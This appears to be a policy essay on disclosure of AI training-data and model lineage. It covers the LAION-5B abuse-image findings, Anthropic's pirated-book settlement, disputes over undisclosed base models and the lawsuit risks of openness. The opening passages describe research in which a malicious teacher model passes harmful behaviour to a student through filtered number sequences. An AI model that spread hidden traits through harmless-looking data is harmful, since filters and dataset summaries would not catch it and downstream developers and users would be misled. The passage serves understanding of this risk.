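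A harmful trait also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a student on numbers from a teacher that gave malicious answers, after removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from normal teachers. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

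A simplified calculation shows why shared origin matters. Suppose the student has the original weights and the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change Δ. If J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One small training step to copy those outputs moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and Δ is |JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves closer, whatever the data is about. The calculation no longer applies if the two models start from different weights.

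A description of the dataset would not have revealed this hazard, because "sequences of numbers" is accurate and sounds harmless. A reader would need to know which model generated the numbers, what was wrong with it and whether the student model had the same base model. California's law doesn't require developers to disclose any of this. The EU template covers only models on the market, so a developer could leave out the name of an internal model with a harmful trait.

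Filtering did not remove the hazard either, so it matters more who made such data and how. A developer could, for example, avoid datasets from anonymous uploaders, whatever their content looks like. That would reduce the risk from strangers, but a trusted developer can also pass on a trait without knowing it.

Accurate lineage records would be most useful after someone discovered a problem. If researchers found that a popular dataset made models misbehave, they would want to warn everyone who had trained on it or built on a model that had. But in the 2026 licence audit, only about a quarter of the models had a link to any identifiable dataset, so most of the others could have used the harmful one without showing up in a search of those links.

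## Cases in which a model's or dataset's origins came to light

In December 2023, a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train several popular image generators. In other cases, authors learned that AI companies had downloaded pirated books, and users discovered that a company had built its supposedly new model on someone else's.

No disclosure law revealed any of these origins, so the cases cannot show what a mandate would do. They are better evidence of how developers respond once people find out where a model or dataset came from. They are also a biased sample, because nobody can study datasets whose problems were never discovered.

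### LAION-5B

LAION-5B contained about 5.8 billion links to captioned images. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had said publicly that they trained it on some of those images. Outsiders could therefore inspect the data and knew of at least one important model trained on it.

David Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the dataset mainly by comparing image fingerprints (short codes computed from each file) with databases of known abuse images. According to the AI Incident Database, most American institutions cannot legally view such images, even to check them. The researchers therefore reported their matches to child-protection organisations, and a Canadian one confirmed them where possible, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child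 Abuse*.

The search found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images. LAION later counted 2,236, including dead links, or about one in every 2.6 million links in the dataset. At that rate, a random sample of a million links has about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. A developer could have written an accurate summary of LAION-5B without knowing that the images were there, and nobody could have found them by reading the summary. To find them, Thiel needed the full dataset and a database to compare it with.

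LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19 and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from the press, only a day before Stanford published them. Thiel told Tech Policy Press that he had started work in about September (*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). The complaint is fair, because an earlier warning would have let LAION stop distributing the links sooner.

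In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version of its list of image links. It had checked the old list against more than 16 million fingerprints of known illegal images, supplied by child-protection organisations, and removed every match. It also removed tens of millions of other links, so that developers could clean an old copy by deleting whatever was missing from the new one, without learning which links led to illegal images. LAION now advises anyone building a dataset from the web to get such fingerprints first, because its own filters had missed these images.

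LAION could not recall the old copies, and it continued to publish its data. It argues that outsiders can check and correct an open dataset, while companies such as OpenAI and Google keep theirs closed. The episode supports that argument, because Thiel could not have run the same search on a private dataset.

The discovery had much less effect on models already trained. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered LAION's data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford group thought the images were probably still making it easier for AI tools to produce harmful pictures.

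An older version, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. The company Runway took it down on August 29, 2024, days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still available. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, but the timing suggests that the researcher's question influenced it.

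Taking down the original did not remove the models derived from it. In a case study published by the Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety group Thorn reported that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular means of generating abuse images in offenders' dark-web communities. Thorn blamed both the abuse images in the training data and the combination of sexual images of adults with ordinary images of children. Deleting 2,236 links would not have dealt with that combination. LAION's stricter edition also removes most sexual images, but it can only affect models trained in future.

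### How authors found the pirated books

Meta named Books3, a collection of pirated books, in its first Llama paper. Shawn Presser, an independent developer, had made the collection in response to OpenAI, which had mentioned two datasets called "books1" and "books2" without explaining what they contained. Presser suspected that "books2" was the whole of Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. In October 2020 he responded with Books3, made by copying 196,640 books from a different pirate site. OpenAI's vague disclosure gave authors no useful information and encouraged another developer to collect pirated books.

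EleutherAI then included Books3 in The Pile, a large open dataset. It named the pirate site in its paper and stated in the datasheet that almost all of the books were under copyright. Three authors cited these documents in their *First Amended Complaint* (2024) against Anthropic, along with a 2021 paper in which Anthropic said it had taken most of a dataset from The Pile. In July 2024 a company spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic had used The Pile for Claude, and the authors filed their original suit the following month.

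The authors learned only about Books3 from these public statements. They learned about Anthropic's other books through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. The figures in the table come from the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Source | When Anthropic acquired it | Size | How authors learned of it |
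|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | Early 2021 | 196,640 books | Public statements about The Pile |
| LibGen | June 2021 | At least 5 million copies | Discovery |
| Pirate Library Mirror | July 2022 | At least 2 million copies | Discovery |
| Print books, bought and scanned | From 2024 | Millions of copies | Discovery |

Anthropic's voluntary statements had therefore revealed less than 3% of the pirated copies. To find the rest, the authors' lawyers made 186 requests for documents, fought over 17 discovery motions and received more than 2 million pages, according to their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026). They say that Anthropic "vigorously resisted" and revealed the two larger libraries only just before an important deadline.

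The lawyers had an interest in stressing how hard they had worked. But Judge William Alsup also noted that Anthropic had produced a spreadsheet showing what data went into various models and then taken it back. The EU's AI Office could find a hidden library only by going far beyond its check of the template.

### What the settlement changed

Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic made fair use of books when it trained Claude on them and when it scanned print copies it had bought, but not when it kept a permanent library of pirated copies. Where Anthropic got each copy therefore mattered more than whether it had trained on that copy.

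Anthropic agreed to settle that August. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), it pays $1.5 billion in four instalments, the last due in September 2027. The deal covers 482,460 books, at about $3,000 each before fees. It excludes most of the seven million copies because they were duplicates or the books lacked a standard book number or a timely copyright registration. The payment comes to about $214 a copy across all seven million.

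Anthropic must also destroy the files from the two libraries and any copies made from them. In return, the owners give up their claims over what Anthropic did with the listed books before late August 2025. They do not license Anthropic to train on the books in future, and they can still sue if Claude reproduces their work.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on July 20, 2026, in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By then, rightsholders had claimed 91.3% of the books. Some of them wanted licensing schemes, credit for sources in Claude's answers, or the deletion of models, but she held that these requests were outside the scope of the settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that three notices of appeal, two of them from law firms over fees, could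 delay the payments, and that publishers will often receive half of the money.

The settlement does not require Anthropic to publicly document its training data. In it, Anthropic states that no part of LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror was in the training data of any model it released commercially. The statement does not cover Books3 or unreleased models. Alsup found that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of all three collections, so the statement can be true only if Anthropic never commercially released the models trained on LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic's later summary for the EU names no scraped domains, which suggests that the case did not make the company much more open about its sources.

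Anthropic changed how it obtained books before the authors sued. According to Alsup's order, it had for legal reasons become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked major publishers about licences that spring but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic instead bought and scanned millions of print books, many of them second-hand.

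This is good evidence that the fear of liability can change a developer's conduct. Anthropic made the change six months before the lawsuit and before California passed AB 2013, so neither could have caused it. But the change did not lead to licensing. Alsup's ruling then made licensing less necessary, because a developer in Anthropic's position could buy and train on a used copy, the sale of which normally earns the author nothing.

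The case also helps separate the effect of disclosure from that of liability. The public learned about the pirated libraries and the scanned books in the same proceedings, but only the pirated libraries cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, because they supported a copyright claim. Exposure of the scanned books, which did not, cost it fairly little. Still, these authors would have had much less to base a lawsuit on without Anthropic's earlier statements about The Pile, though most of the evidence came from the court's power to compel documents.

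The Association of American Publishers expects the settlement to warn every AI company that copying from pirate libraries has serious consequences. That is plausible, although The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no legal precedent. But the warning is about piracy, so a developer could respond by buying books without publishing anything more about its data.

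### Hidden base models

Disputes over base models have usually involved a smaller or more secretive developer and a model whose weights anyone could download. The accused developers responded in different ways.

In May 2024 three student developers, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They said they had trained it for less than $500. Users soon noticed that its structure and code closely matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese start-up ModelBest.

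MiniCPM's developers then tested Llama3-V on ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua. They had never released their labelled images of these characters, yet Llama3-V could read the characters and made the same kinds of mistakes as MiniCPM. The students behind Llama3-V first said that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. In early June two of them apologised, said the third had written the code, and withdrew the model.

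The test worked because the labelled images were private. If MiniCPM's developers had published them, the students could have claimed to have trained on the same images. An upstream developer that discloses all its data therefore gives up one way to prove that someone copied its model, although comparing weights would still work.

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a large language model. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the model's weights and those in Qwen2.5-14B, from Huawei's competitor Alibaba. Huawei's research laboratory denied that it had built the model by further training another company's, and said it had followed the licences on any open-source code it used.

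This evidence is weaker than the evidence in the Llama3-V case. HonestAGI compared how widely the weights varied from layer to layer, and models with similar designs and training methods could show similar patterns without sharing an origin. The group also did not establish how often its method would wrongly link unrelated models. An anonymous writer who claimed to work on Pangu later alleged that the team had copied other models, but nobody has publicly confirmed who the writer was. The accusation remains unproved, and Huawei did not withdraw the model.

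Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, so Huawei could lawfully have built on it as long as it kept the required notices. If Huawei did build on Qwen and hid it, it probably did so more to protect its reputation than to avoid a licensing problem, since it presented Pangu as its own work, trained on its own chips.

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, announced a coding model called Composer 2 without naming its base model. A user found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder said the company should have mentioned Kimi from the start and would credit the base of its next model. Moonshot said Cursor was using Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor had failed to disclose the base model but had not stolen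 it.

To show how much work Cursor had done, one of its executives added that the base model, Kimi, accounted for only about a quarter of the computation that went into Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training took about three times as much computation as Kimi's. That is about nine times the threshold at which the European Commission treats a fine-tuner as a provider. If both models were on the EU market and Composer 2 counts as general-purpose, Cursor would have had to name Kimi in a training-data summary, though the AI Office could not yet enforce that duty.

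In all three disputes, any change came from the downstream developer. The students withdrew their model and Cursor promised to give credit, but Huawei conceded nothing. The upstream developers had little reason to change, because others had allegedly used their work without credit. The disputes also did not reveal what data MiniCPM, Qwen or Kimi had been trained on. A company that now knows its coding assistant is built on Kimi still cannot tell whether Moonshot had permission to use the code in Kimi's training data.

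### The price of openness

Developers could reasonably conclude from the copyright cases that disclosing nothing is safer. The table shows what five developers had disclosed before authors or artists sued them.

| Developer | Disclosure before the suit | Suit |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI | Trained on images from LAION | January 2023 |
| OpenAI | Two book datasets, contents not described | June 2023 |
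| Meta | Books3, by name | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | The Pile, which included Books3 | August 2024 |
| Apple | RedPajama, which included Books3 | September 2025 |

A developer that honestly names its training dataset can be sued over what someone else put in it. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) reports that Apple had named only RedPajama, an open dataset. The plaintiffs learned that RedPajama included Books3 from a description that had been on Hugging Face until April 2024.

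LAION's openness also led to a lawsuit. The non-profit had published its dataset as a list that anyone could check, and a German photographer, Robert Kneschke, found one of his pictures in the data. He sued LAION in Hamburg, and the court ruled for LAION in 2024.

Authors sued OpenAI despite its secrecy, about a week before they sued Meta. They relied partly on OpenAI's brief mention of the two book datasets and partly on ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books. Despite Meta's disclosure, a judge ruled for it in June 2025 on the main question of training, because the authors had not produced enough evidence that the training harmed the market for their books.

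Anthropic's statements about The Pile helped to start the lawsuit, but the $1.5 billion settlement compensates owners only for the two libraries that Anthropic had not disclosed. Alsup refused to let the authors sue as a group over Books3, which was part of The Pile, because its records were too poor to identify the books and their owners reliably.

LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror came with catalogues of titles, authors and book numbers, which helped the lawyers match the files to copyright registrations. In response, a developer might discard such records so that nobody can reconstruct what it used, which would be worse than keeping them but not disclosing them. Provenance documentation depends on these records, which is another reason for a law to make developers keep them.

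The lawsuits have continued since the settlement. Writer Beware reports that about 100 authors and publishers who left it have brought their own cases. Another company filed the *Cognella Inc v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026) in May. Once a developer's sources are known, its legal costs can keep growing for years.

Five lawsuits are too few to measure how much openness raises a developer's risk of being sued. That would require knowing how many developers used pirated books, how many of them said so, and what share of those who did and didn't say so were sued. If 20 others used Books3 without saying so and none has been sued, silence has been very effective at preventing lawsuits. If hardly any others used it, authors may simply have sued the richest companies.

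A mandate could make openness less of a disadvantage, because authors would no longer learn about training data only from developers that volunteered the information. The EU template does this for public datasets such as The Pile by requiring any developer that relied heavily on one to name it. But California's standard is looser, so the few developers that name their datasets still make themselves easier to sue.
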